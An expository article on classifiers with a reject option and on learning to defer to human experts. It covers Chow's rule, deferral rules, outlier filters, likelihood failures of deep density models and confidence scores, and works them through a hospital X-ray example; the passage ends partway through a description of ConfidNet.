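# Learning to reject predictions and defer to humans: rejectors placed before, after and inside the predictor

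## What is a rejector, and when should it withhold a prediction?

A rejector decides, case by case, whether a machine learning system uses a predictive model's answer or withholds it. The model is called the predictor. When the rejector withholds an answer, the case may go to a person, to a further test, or nowhere. Different branches of the literature call the rejector and predictor together a classifier with a reject option, a selective classifier or, when a person takes over the rejected cases, a system that learns to defer.

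A rejector is useful in practice because a model can match human experts on average and still do much worse than they do on particular cases. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argued that automating a task therefore requires deciding which cases the algorithm gets, as well as finding out whether the algorithm or the human is better at the task. A good decision needs an estimate of both the algorithm's error and the human's error on each case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give two examples. On online platforms, an algorithm filters out the inappropriate posts that are easy to detect, and human moderators screen the rest. In radiology, neural networks can outperform radiologists at finding pneumonia on chest X-rays, but there are many obstacles to full automation, and a model that sorts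 the images could be an intermediate step. A hospital with such a model will be the example throughout.

### Predictor, rejector, coverage and selective risk

In this example, the input x is an X-ray image, and the predictor h returns an answer h(x), either "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The system outputs h(x) if the rejector r accepts, and a rejection symbol otherwise. Papers differ on which values of r mean rejection. In the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), a value of zero or less means rejection, whereas in Mozannar and Sontag's notation a value of 1 sends the case to the human.

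A perfect rejector would need the true answer to measure how far h(x) is from it. With only two classes, it would even make the predictor redundant, because knowing that "pneumonia" is wrong leaves only the other diagnosis. Real rejectors can only estimate where the predictor goes wrong, and those estimates can be wrong too.

Two numbers describe how the pair performs. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system uses the predictor's answer. Selective risk is the error rate on those cases; *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) defines it for any loss function as the expected loss on accepted cases divided by the coverage. Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, uses the model's answer on 800 of them, and later finds 24 of those answers wrong. Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 24/800, or 3%. (Older papers often report errors as a share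 of all cases, including rejected ones, which here would be 2.4%.) Either number is easy to improve by making the other worse. A system that answered only on its most certain image would probably never err, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore usually plot selective risk against coverage for all possible cut-offs, and often summarize the curve as one number when they compare methods.

Selective risk leaves out the other 200 images. If the radiologists misread 40 of those, the hospital's overall error rate is 64 in 1,000, or 6.4%, more than double the model's 3% error rate on the images it classifies. The two decision rules derived later differ in whether they count those 40 errors.

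### Ambiguity and novelty

A prediction can be risky for two different reasons. In ambiguity rejection, the system withholds an answer because the predictor cannot tell the possible answers apart. Hendrickx and colleagues give two causes, neither of which more training data would fix. First, the relation between input and answer may not be deterministic. For example, some lungs with pneumonia and some without produce much the same image, perhaps because the image lacks the information that would separate them, such as a blood test result. Second, the predictor may be unable to represent the true relation, as when a model that can only draw straight boundaries has to follow a curved one.

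In novelty rejection, the system withholds a prediction because the input is unlike anything in the training data. A medical image, for example, may come from a broken sensor or from a kind of patient missing from the training data. Conditions may also have changed since the data was collected, or someone may have designed the input to mislead the model. The predictor may well return a confident answer in these cases, but no training example supports it.

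Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, link the two reasons to two standard types of uncertainty. Ambiguity rejection addresses aleatoric uncertainty, the irreducible randomness of the outcome, by abstaining close to the boundary between classes. Novelty rejection addresses part of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce, by abstaining far from the training set. The match is not exact, because errors from a predictor of the wrong form count as epistemic uncertainty in this scheme, while Hendrickx and colleagues classify them as ambiguity.

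The two reasons call for different information, which matters more for building a rejector. Ambiguity is a property of P(y | x), the probability of each answer y given the input x, while novelty is a property of P(x), the probability of meeting such an input at all. Most classifiers in use, including ordinary neural networks, learn P(y | x) or just the boundary between classes, and don't represent P(x). A score computed from such a classifier's output probabilities can therefore flag an ambiguous X-ray but is a poor guide to whether the X-ray is of a familiar kind.

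### Three placements, and a separate matter of training order

Hendrickx and colleagues sort rejectors by the flow of data at the moment the system handles a case.

A separate rejector, r(x), receives only the input. It typically filters inputs before they reach the predictor. In the hospital example, it checks whether an incoming image resembles the training images and passes only those that do to the model. A dependent rejector, r(x, h), runs after the predictor and uses its output or internal state. The most common version compares the predictor's confidence with a threshold. An integrated rejector is part of the predictor itself. A single model has "reject" as an additional output alongside "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and the output with the highest score is the system's decision.

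Whether a rejector sits before, after or inside the predictor depends on the data flow, which the notation can obscure. Once the predictor is fixed, its output depends only on x, so any rejector can be written as r(x), even one that uses the predictor's output. Mozannar and Sontag write r(x) and h(x) as two functions of the input, but in their method a single network with one extra output for deferral computes both, so the rejector is integrated.

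Rejectors can also be classified by the order of training. In sequential training, engineers fit one component, normally the predictor, and then fit the rejector with the predictor frozen. In joint training, one procedure fits both, so that each can adjust to the other. The survey prefers joint training where it is practical, because a predictor trained alone is fitted partly to cases that it will never have to answer. But sequential training works on a model somebody else has already built.

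People confuse the two classifications partly because certain combinations are so common. A threshold on a finished model's confidence is both dependent and sequential, and an extra output is both integrated and joint. But other combinations exist. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a 2020 system in which Asif and Minhas trained two neural networks, a predictor and a rejector, together on a single objective. The rejector is still separate, because in use it runs on the input alone. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel also trained a predictor and a rejector together, but their rejector is dependent because it receives both the input and the predictor's output.

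| Placement | What the rejector receives in use | Example with sequential training | Example with joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, r(x) | The input only | An outlier detector fitted to the training images | Asif and Minhas's two networks |
| Dependent, r(x, h) | The predictor's output or internal state, often the input too | A threshold on a finished model's confidence | The rejector of Madras and colleagues |
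| Integrated | Nothing separate: "reject" is one output of a single model | None, by the survey's definition | The extra deferral output of Mozannar and Sontag |

Some methods do not fit neatly even into this table. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) alternates during training between deciding which cases should go to the human and improving the predictor on the rest. Those decisions use the true labels and the human's recorded answers, neither of which exists for a new case. After the last round, the method therefore fits an additional model that imitates the resulting split from the input alone. This model is the final rejector, and it is trained after the predictor and used separately from it, even though the predictor has already adapted to the division of labour.

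The terminology adds to the confusion because "two-stage" has two meanings. Madras and colleagues call their set-up a "two-stage framework" because the machine acts first and the human second at run time, whereas more recent work on deferral uses "two-stage" to mean that the rejector is trained after the predictor.

### Chow's rule

The oldest rule for when a rejector should withhold an answer comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation who worked on machines for reading characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents. He published it in 1957 and returned to it at IBM in 1970. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. Recent authors mostly cite the 1970 paper as the source, but that paper credits the optimal rule to the 1957 one.

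Chow's design had one channel for each character and an additional rejection channel. A rejected document went to what the 1970 paper calls "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection". The 1957 version could assign a different loss to each kind of error, since registering a four as an asterisk may do less harm than registering it as a nine. The standard version is now simpler. A correct answer has a loss of 0, and an error has a loss of 1. A rejection has a fixed loss c whatever happens to the case afterwards, and this condition defines abstention.

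The derivation takes a few lines. Suppose that the probabilities P(y | x) are known.

1. If the system answers y, it errs with probability 1 − P(y | x), and that is also its expected cost.
2. The cheapest answer is the most probable one. Call its probability p. The expected cost of answering is then 1 − p.
3. Rejecting costs c.
4. Rejecting is cheaper when c < 1 − p, in other words when **p < 1 − c**.

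If the two sides are equal, both choices are equally good. The overall loss is an average over cases, so making the choice with the lower expected loss on every case minimises it. With c = 0.2, the system answers when its best answer has a probability above 0.8.

In practice, a correct answer rarely costs exactly 0 and an error exactly 1, so the cost of a rejection has to be rescaled. The rescaled cost is the cost of a rejection minus the cost of a correct answer, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of a correct answer. If a misdiagnosis costs the hospital $10,000, a second look $2,000 and a correct reading nothing, the rescaled cost is 0.2 and the threshold is again 0.8.

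Several properties follow, most of which Chow worked out in 1970. The system never rejects anything if c exceeds 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of classes, because the largest of n probabilities cannot be smaller than 1/n. With two classes, a rejection must therefore be less than half as bad as an error to be useful. The error rate can never exceed c, since every accepted case has at most that chance of being wrong. Cases right at the threshold are wrong with probability c, so with c = 0.2 the hospital rejects five more images for each further error it avoids, and the model would have read four of those five correctly. Rejecting the least certain cases prevents the most errors per rejection. With two classes, every second rejection near 50:50 prevents an error, and avoiding each further error takes more rejections as the system moves on to cases where the model is more confident.

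The rule only needs the estimated probability to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with the same c of 0.2, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. This tolerance helps when estimates are slightly off, but not when the estimate is 0.96 and the true probability is 0.5.

### When a particular human takes the case

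Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection. That was reasonable for a character-reading machine that passed its rejections to a clerk, because the clerk could read nearly all of them. It is less reasonable when the rejections go to a radiologist, who cannot read nearly every case correctly. Madras and colleagues, who named learning to defer, give an example from skin cancer. If a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor it defers to is even worse, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. For a disease that the doctor knows well, the model should defer more often than its own uncertainty would suggest.

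Deferral means passing the case to a particular human or other expert, whose accuracy affects the decision to defer. The derivation is the same as before, with one term replaced. Let q be the probability that the human answers correctly given the input x, and let k be the penalty for consulting the human, whether or not the answer is correct.

1. Answering with the predictor costs 1 − p on average, as in Chow's rule.
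2. Deferring costs 1 − q for the human's errors, plus k.
3. Deferring is cheaper when 1 − q + k < 1 − p, in other words when **q − k > p**.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that, without a consultation cost, the best possible system defers when the human is at least as likely to be right as the predictor's best answer. They note that a consultation cost is easy to add and may vary from case to case. Researchers set this cost by judgement. For instance, the experiments in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) add 0.05 to the expert's error for each query.

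*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) generalises Chow's rule by letting the cost of rejection depend on the case. Setting that cost to 1 − q + k gives the deferral rule. Conversely, Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer reduces to ordinary rejection if the human's loss is the same on every case. Using a fixed c therefore means implicitly assuming that the human is equally accurate on every case. With k = 0.05, for example, a rejection cost of 0.2 describes a radiologist who is right 85% of the time on every image, easy or hard, which is not true of any real radiologist.

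Two details of q are easy to get wrong. First, q is a probability given x, the input the machine receives, although the human may have more information. In the framework of Madras and colleagues, the decision-maker has additional data that the model never receives, and the rejector has to predict from x alone how much that data will help. Second, when experts disagree, Okati and colleagues show that replacing their individual answers with the average gives a biased estimate of the loss. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 5, and half the experts estimate 0 while the other half estimate 10. Their average is exactly right, but the case will go to a single expert, who will be off by 5.

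Neither p nor q is known in practice. The training data must include past human decisions, and directly minimising the number of errors is computationally hard, so researchers now study how to design training objectives for deferral. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri pioneered the joint training of a predictor and a deferral function in 2016, and Madras and colleagues then included the human's decisions in the training objective. Research has grown quickly since then, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists extensions to several experts, to experts absent from the training data and to rejectors trained after the predictor.

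### A limit on human time

Hospitals seldom know c or k. They are more likely to know that their radiologists can read 200 of the day's 1,000 images. The solution under such a limit has the same form as when c and k are known.

For abstention, the hospital wants the lowest selective risk at a coverage of 80%. If it rejects an image with a 10% risk of error and keeps one with a 30% risk, swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors without changing the coverage. The best strategy is therefore to rank all images by their risk of error and reject the riskiest fifth, because any other choice could be improved by such a swap. Franc and colleagues prove more generally that the best strategy is a cut-off on this ranking, whether the designer fixes a cost of rejection, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Only the position of the cut-off differs between these settings, with a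 random choice among cases exactly at the cut-off where necessary.

A rejector used in this way therefore does not need accurate probabilities, just a score that puts the cases in the right order. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the usual way to set the cut-off, which is to compute the score on labelled cases held out from training and, for 80% coverage, place the cut-off at the 20th percentile of confidence.

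For deferral, Okati and colleagues prove that, for any fixed predictor, the best policy ranks cases by the predictor's expected loss minus the human's and sends the top of the list to the human, up to the permitted share. The cut-off on that difference is never below zero, so the predictor keeps any case on which the human is expected to do worse, even if the permitted share has not been reached.

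Deferring when the difference exceeds a cut-off is equivalent to applying the deferral rule with a consultation cost equal to that cut-off. Limiting the radiologists' time therefore has the same effect as charging for it. The scarcer their time, the higher the charge, and the larger the expected gain needed to justify deferring a case.

### Four X-rays

We can apply both rules, with c = 0.2 and k = 0.05, to four invented images. Case A is clear-cut, and case B is ambiguous. Case C comes from a scanner that produced none of the training images. The model's output for it is 0.96, but the model is right on only half of such images. In case D, the radiologist knows the patient's history, which the image does not show.

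| Case | Model's stated probability | Human's chance of being right | Chow's rule: reject below 0.80 | Human's chance minus 0.05 | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 0.97 | 0.98 | Answer | 0.93 | Answer |
| B, ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.50 | **Reject** | 0.45 | Answer |
| C, unfamiliar scanner | 0.96 (in truth 0.50) | 0.90 | Answer | 0.85 | Answer |
| D, known history | 0.85 | 0.97 | Answer | 0.92 | **Defer** |

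In Case A, deferring is not worthwhile because of the consultation cost. The radiologist is better than the model by one percentage point, but the consultation cost is five points.

The two rules give different answers on case B, and which is right depends on where a withheld image goes. If it goes to this radiologist, whose reading is no better than a coin toss, the expected loss is 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55, against 0.45 if the model answers, so the deferral rule is right. If it goes to a CT scan that gives a definite diagnosis for a loss of 0.2, Chow's rule is right. The deferral rule misses this option because it compares the model only with the radiologist.

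In case D, by contrast, the model's probability of 0.85 clears Chow's threshold, so it answers, with an expected loss of 0.15. Deferring would reduce the expected loss to 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. The rejector can detect this only if the image carries some trace of the patient's history, such as surgical clips, and radiologists did well on such images in the past. Without such a trace, the rejector cannot distinguish case D from any other image with a score of 0.85.

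The two rankings differ in the same way. If the radiologist has time for only one of the four images, ranking them by the model's uncertainty selects B, on which the radiologist is worse than the model, while ranking them by the difference in expected error selects D.

Both rules fail to withhold the prediction in case C, where the most is at stake. Letting the model answer has a true expected cost of 0.50, while deferring would cost 0.15. Either rule would have withheld the prediction if it had used the correct figure of 0.50 instead of 0.96. If all withheld images go to the radiologist, the true expected costs over the four cases total 1.13 for the model alone, 1.23 for Chow's rule and 1.06 for the deferral rule. Chow's rule does worse than having no rejector because it sends the radiologist the one image on which the radiologist is weakest. Deferring both C and D would reduce the total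 to 0.71. These numbers are illustrative and don't show how often each kind of case occurs in a hospital, but the mechanism is general, because both derivations assume that the probabilities are known, and a real rejector has only the predictor's estimates of them.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a different threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues also advise against Chow's rule for scores estimated from data, and prefer to set the threshold from the classifier's true and false positive rates on real examples. Both remedies help with errors that appear in the tuning data, so they do little for case C if all of that data came from the old scanner. A stricter threshold would not help much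 either, because C's score of 0.96 is just below the plain case A's 0.97, and a cut-off between them would also reject D.

Chow's 1970 paper contains a check that would expose the problem, but only after the fact. If the probabilities are right, the error rate can be calculated from them without the true answers, so a gap between the calculated and observed rates shows that the model of the data is wrong. If the hospital had radiologists label a hundred images from the new scanner, all with scores near 0.96, it would expect about four errors and find about fifty. To stop such an image on the day it arrives, the rejector needs evidence other than the stated probability, and the most obvious source is the image itself.

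## What can a rejector placed before the predictor detect?

A rejector placed before the predictor can detect that an input is unlike the training data, as with the X-ray from the unfamiliar scanner. With other training, it can also learn which kinds of input the predictor tends to get wrong. Most separate rejectors check only for unfamiliar inputs. To build one, an engineer fits a model to the training inputs, usually without their labels. The model scores how unusual each new input is, and if the score is above a cut-off, the system rejects the input without running the predictor.

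### Three ways to score an input

The rejector first represents an image as a list of numbers. These can be its pixels or its features, which are summary measurements that a neural network computes from the pixels. Each image is then a point in a space with many dimensions, and the score depends on where a new image's point lies relative to the training points.

One-class classifiers draw a boundary around the training data. Support vector data description, for instance, looks for a small sphere that encloses most of the training points, with a penalty for each point left outside. It scores an input by its distance from the centre and rejects it if that distance exceeds the radius. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that using such a boundary amounts to assuming that ordinary inputs are spread evenly inside it and never occur outside it. Some ordinary inputs do fall just beyond the tightest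 sphere, so in 2007 Wu and colleagues proposed enlarging it.

Density models estimate P(x) instead. The simplest one fits a bell curve using the mean and variance of the training points. A Gaussian mixture adds up several such curves, perhaps one for images taken from the front and another for images taken from the side, and the filter rejects any image whose density under the mixture is too low. A mixture can therefore reject an image that falls in the gap between two groups, where a single sphere around both would accept it. When there are many features, estimating how they all vary together takes either an enormous training set or strong assumptions.

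Nearest-neighbour methods don't assume that the training data has a particular shape. The filter measures the distance from the new image to, say, its tenth-nearest training image, and rejects the new image if that distance is large. A single cut-off works badly, though, when some regions are more crowded than others. Suppose the hospital's training set has thousands of adult X-rays, typically 1 unit from their neighbours, and a few dozen children's X-rays, typically 4 units from theirs. A cut-off of 3 would reject nearly every child's X-ray, but raising it to 5 would let in an odd image 4 units from the nearest adult X-rays.

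The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. In the notation of *How to find a unicorn* (2020), with N(x) for the k nearest neighbours of x and lrd for local density, it is

**LOF(x) = average of lrd(o) / lrd(x) over all o in N(x)**

The local density is roughly one divided by the typical distance to the nearest neighbours. A child's image 4 units from other children's images has about the same local density as they do, so its factor is about 1. The odd image near the adults has a local density of about 1/4, while its neighbours have a density of about 1, so its factor is about 4. A cut-off of 2 separates the two images.

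Hendrickx and colleagues warn that an outlier detector can serve as a filter only if it can give a new input a higher score than any training example received. Otherwise, the cut-off rejects either nothing or part of the training data. The isolation forest, a popular detector that measures how quickly random splits separate a point from the rest, can fail in this way. It chooses its splits within the range of the training data, so a point far outside that range tends to be grouped with the most extreme training examples and get much the same score. They therefore recommend the isolation forest only when the training data already contains enough outliers, or when the engineer can refit the forest as new data arrives.

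### Why deep density models rated foreign images as familiar

The proposal to withhold predictions wherever the density is low goes back at least to 1994. Neural networks can represent far more complicated densities than a mixture of bell curves can, so they seemed a natural choice for images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the proposal with such networks and found that it could fail completely.

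Most of their experiments used Glow, a type of model called a normalizing flow. A flow learns a reversible mapping from each image x to a point z, such that the points follow a simple bell curve. The density of the image is then

**log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|**

where the last term corrects for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes the space around x. The researchers trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed densities for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They reported the results in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, and a typical house number got a density about 2<sup>3,300</sup> times that of a typical photograph of the kind the model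 had trained on. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothing, and two other types of generative model behaved in the same way. The effect did not occur in reverse, however. A model trained on house numbers did not prefer the photographs.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, report a detection score below 10% for this pair of datasets. This means that, given one photograph and one house number, comparing their densities identifies the image from outside the training data less than one time in ten, while guessing would identify it half the time.

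Part of the explanation is an identity that Kim and Yoon take from work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem in 2022. Let P be the familiar data, Q the foreign data and p the model. The average log-density of familiar images minus that of foreign images equals

**KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)**

The two KL terms measure how badly the model fits each kind of data, and H is entropy, which is roughly how varied and complex the data is. If the model fits the familiar data perfectly, KL(P‖p) is zero, but the expression can still be negative if the foreign images are much simpler than the familiar ones. House numbers on plain backgrounds, for example, are simpler than photographs of dogs and trucks. So better training alone may not remove the problem.

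*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can assign such high densities to images that it never generates. The probability of generating an image in a region is the density there multiplied by the region's volume, so it can be tiny even where the density is high. Suppose familiar data is spread over a line 10 units long, with a density of about 0.1, and elsewhere there is a spike with a density of 1 that is only 0.001 units wide. A point in the spike has ten times the density of a familiar point, but the model would generate a point there about once in a thousand tries. Simple images occupy such thin regions because they vary in fewer ways. The paper's method therefore accepts an image only if it has a high density and the region around it extends in enough directions. This method matched or beat the best earlier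 results from the same types of model.

Other researchers changed the score differently. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) rejects inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. But for a model trained on celebrity faces, the CIFAR photographs had densities closer to the expected value than new faces did, so no cut-off could reject the photographs and keep the faces. In theory, the best test divides an input's density under the familiar distribution by its density under the foreign one. As *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) notes, the foreign distribution is hard to obtain, so researchers have tried stand-ins such as a model of image backgrounds or a very general image model. *Resultant* (2024) still described the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved.

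Kim and Yoon's remedy is to add random noise to each image before computing its density, with more noise for images that are less similar to a stored bank of training images. Noise raises entropy and so lowers density, especially for foreign images, which receive more of it. This restored the expected order on ten pairs of datasets. It worked about equally well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image. The flow's only information about the image was then the amount of noise, which depends on the image's similarity to its nearest match in the bank. The result therefore supports comparing features with those of stored neighbours at least as much as it supports using deep density models.

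The risk for the hospital is that a broken X-ray detector produces a blank or nearly blank image. Such an image is much simpler than any chest X-ray, so a filter that uses only a flow's density could rate it as more familiar than real X-rays.

### Setting the cut-off, and what one novel case in a hundred does to it

Nobody has a representative sample of everything that might go wrong, so engineers normally set the cut-off using ordinary cases only. As with confidence scores, the hospital can set it at a percentile of held-out cases, for example so that the 50 most unusual of 1,000 ordinary X-rays are above it. The filter will then reject about 5% of ordinary images in use. With 1,000 images, this rate is uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way. The images have to be new to the filter because it scores its training images as more familiar than equally ordinary new ones, so a cut-off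 based on training scores would reject too many ordinary images.

This procedure fixes the share of ordinary cases the filter rejects, but the share of novel cases it catches depends on what those cases are like. Suppose the filter catches 80% of novel cases, 1% of all cases are novel, and the hospital takes 10,000 X-rays.

| | Rejected | Passed to the predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 80 | 20 | 100 |
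| Ordinary | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The filter refers 575 cases to the radiologists, but only 80 of them, or 14%, are novel, because novel cases are rare. If the catch rate is d, the false alarm rate f and the share of novel cases π, the novel share of the referrals is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). With the same filter, half of the referrals are novel only when about 6% of all cases are novel. If the hospital replaces a scanner and 20% of images become novel, 80% of the referrals will be novel.

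Whether referring 575 cases is worthwhile depends on the cost of the radiologists' time. With the invented figures for the image from the unfamiliar scanner and for the clear-cut one, and a consultation cost of 0.05, each novel case caught reduces the expected loss by 0.35, or 28 in total. Each ordinary case referred adds 0.04, or about 20 in total. The filter therefore reduces the expected loss slightly overall, but it would increase it if the consultation cost were above about 0.064. This calculation probably understates the benefit a little, because the ordinary images that the filter rejects are the most unusual ones, and the predictor may be weaker than average on them.

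### A filter for sleep recordings

Van der Plas, Meert and Davis (2021), in *A reject option for automated sleep stage scoring*, used the local outlier factor in this way. Sleep stage scoring divides a night's recording of brain waves and other signals into short segments and labels each with a stage, such as deep or dreaming sleep. Their filter flags recordings that differ substantially from the training set and works with any scoring model. They also suggest using it to find populations missing from the training set.

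Children are a likely example. According to Baumert, Hartmann and Phan (2023), most databases that developers use for sleep scoring contain only adults, although children have more slow-wave sleep and stronger brain activity in several frequency bands. Models built on these databases may therefore make large errors on children.

A filter needs less accuracy to reveal a missing population than to decide individual cases. With the rates used above, most rejected recordings would still be ordinary ones. But if the filter rejects 80% of children's recordings and 5% of adults', a clinic that compares the two groups needs only a few dozen children to see the problem. It can then collect children's recordings and retrain the model. A group would be harder to spot if the clinic hadn't recorded the characteristic that defines it.

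### Do the advantages hold up?

Separate rejectors work with any predictor, including a finished one, which Hendrickx and colleagues list as one of several advantages. This matters to a hospital that buys a model and has no access to its internal workings. But the filter needs the predictor's training data, or a sample much like it, and a vendor may be unwilling to share patients' images. If the vendor later retrains the model on images from the new scanner, the old filter will keep rejecting them until someone refits it.

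Another advantage is that the predictor has fewer cases to process. In the example above, it runs on 9,425 images instead of 10,000. The filter still runs on all 10,000, so the system saves computation only if the filter uses less than 5.75% as much computation per image as the predictor. A nearest-neighbour search through millions of stored images may use more than that when the predictor is a small network. The savings can be large if the predictor needs a lot of computation or the filter rejects a large share of cases.

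According to the survey, separate rejectors also make it clear why the system withheld a prediction. A nearest-neighbour filter does this well because it can show the closest training images next to the rejected one, so a radiologist can judge whether the difference matters. A density from a flow provides no such comparison. Even a good explanation covers only why the image is unusual, and the predictor may still predict correctly on that image, for example if the new scanner just prints its label in a different corner.

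The filter's main limitation is that it has no information about where the predictor errs. Of the four X-rays, it rejects C, provided that the scanner's effect shows up in the features, but it accepts the ambiguous B. Image B may have hundreds of close neighbours in the training data, half with pneumonia and half without. The filter accepts B because it resembles these images, and does not use their labels, which would reveal the ambiguity.

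### Predicting errors from the input alone

A separate rejector can do better on images like B if its training includes the predictor's mistakes. The simplest method is to run a finished predictor on labelled cases it has not trained on, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a second model to predict the mark from the input. Asif and Minhas (2019), in *Generalized Learning with Rejection for Classification and Regression Problems*, instead trained the two networks together, with an objective that penalises both wrong predictions and wrong rejections. If the predictor keeps failing on a certain kind of input, the rejector learns to reject similar inputs. On synthetic data and standard benchmarks, the method matched or outperformed earlier ones. The methods also differ in how they train, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement.

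Hendrickx and colleagues found only a few separate rejectors for ambiguous cases, probably because such a rejector has to reproduce the predictor's behaviour without access to it. A predictor that is wrong 3% of the time also makes only about 30 errors on 1,000 labelled images, which is very little data for learning what the errors have in common. The rejector needs retraining whenever the predictor changes, so it loses the main practical advantage of a novelty filter. It also does not reliably protect against case C, because its training data contains no errors on images from the new scanner.

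### Routing a question before any model answers it

Language-model routers use the same idea to reduce costs. A company may run a small, cheap model and a large, expensive one, with a router that chooses which one answers each question. Engineers can give both models a set of past questions, grade the answers, and train the router to predict from the question alone how likely each model is to answer correctly. The router then applies the deferral rule, with the large model in place of the radiologist.

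The alternative is to let the small model answer first and pass the question to the large model if the answer looks doubtful. Suppose the large model costs 20 units per question, the small one costs 1, and 30% of questions go to the large model. Routing in advance costs an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 units per question. Answering first costs 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units, plus the cost of checking the answer. Leaving out the cost of checking, routing in advance saves only about 4%. If the small model costs 10 units, the averages are 13 and 16, and the saving is 19%. Routing in advance also means the user doesn't wait for an answer that the system then discards.

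The drawback is that the router can't use evidence from the small model's answer. Some questions are visibly hard, such as a request for the product of two twelve-digit numbers. But two questions about painters' birthplaces can differ only in the painter's name, and one painter may have appeared thousands of times in the small model's training data and the other never. A router can tell these questions apart only if it has learned something about which names the small model can answer questions about. If the small model answers each question five times, though, it will probably give the same town every time for the famous painter and several different towns for the obscure one.

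## How does a rejector placed after the predictor use its confidence?

A dependent rejector computes a confidence score from the predictor and withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold. For example, if a language model answers a question about a painter's birthplace five times, the score can be the share of answers that name the same town. The score determines the order in which the system rejects cases and the threshold determines how many it rejects, so engineers can choose the two separately.

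### Scores from one set of output probabilities

The last step of a neural-network classifier computes a number z for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

**p<sub>j</sub> = exp(z<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(z<sub>k</sub>)**

The most common confidence score is the highest class probability. Another score, the margin, is the highest probability minus the second highest. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, so low entropy means high confidence.

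With two classes, as in the hospital example, all three measures put the images in the same order, because each depends only on how far the larger probability is above 0.5. With more classes the orders can differ. Suppose a model choosing among six diagnoses gives one image probabilities of 0.50 for the first diagnosis, 0.49 for the second and 0.01 for the third. It gives another image 0.45 for the first diagnosis and 0.11 for each of the others. The highest class probability and entropy both rank the first image as more confident, while the margin ranks the second higher (0.34 against 0.01). If the probabilities are right, the highest class probability p always gives the correct order, because 1 − p is the risk of error in Chow's rule. Here that risk is 50% for the first image and 55% for the second. Using the margin or entropy instead can reduce errors further only where the probabilities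 are wrong.

Highest probability, margin and entropy cannot distinguish a correct prediction from a wrong one when both have the same set of probabilities. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a correct answer with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 and a wrong one with 0.35 and 0.65. All three measures are identical for the two answers, so a rejector needs other evidence to tell them apart.

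### Disagreement, distance and learned error predictors

An ensemble supplies more evidence by training several networks from different random starting points and averaging their probabilities. Suppose the first of five networks gives two X-rays a 0.90 probability of pneumonia. The other four give nearly the same figure for one image, but 0.60, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.70 for the other, which lowers its average to 0.71 and moves it down the ranking. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as using one. Monte Carlo dropout takes less. It runs one network repeatedly with a random part of its units switched off each time, and uses the variation between runs to gauge confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, found that dropout did about as well as the highest class probability on the small CIFAR photographs.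 On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes, the error rate at 60% coverage was more than 20% with dropout and 10% with the highest class probability.

Distance-based scores compare the case with stored training examples. Trust Score, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2018, divides the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class. If the model classifies an image as pneumonia, and the nearest pneumonia image is 2 units away and the nearest healthy one is 6, the score is 3. If those distances are 4 and 3, the score is 0.75, which is below 1 because the healthy image is closer. Unlike an outlier filter, Trust Score uses the training labels and the model's prediction, so it can flag an ambiguous image even in a region with many training examples. Corbière and colleagues point out that the search is slow with large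 datasets and that distances become less meaningful in high dimensions.

A third option is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. A separate rejector would have to do this from the input alone, but a dependent one can use the predictor's internal features, as Corbière and colleagues' ConfidNet does.

1. Train a classifier in the usual way and freeze it.
2. For each labelled image, record the probability that the classifier gives to the true class.
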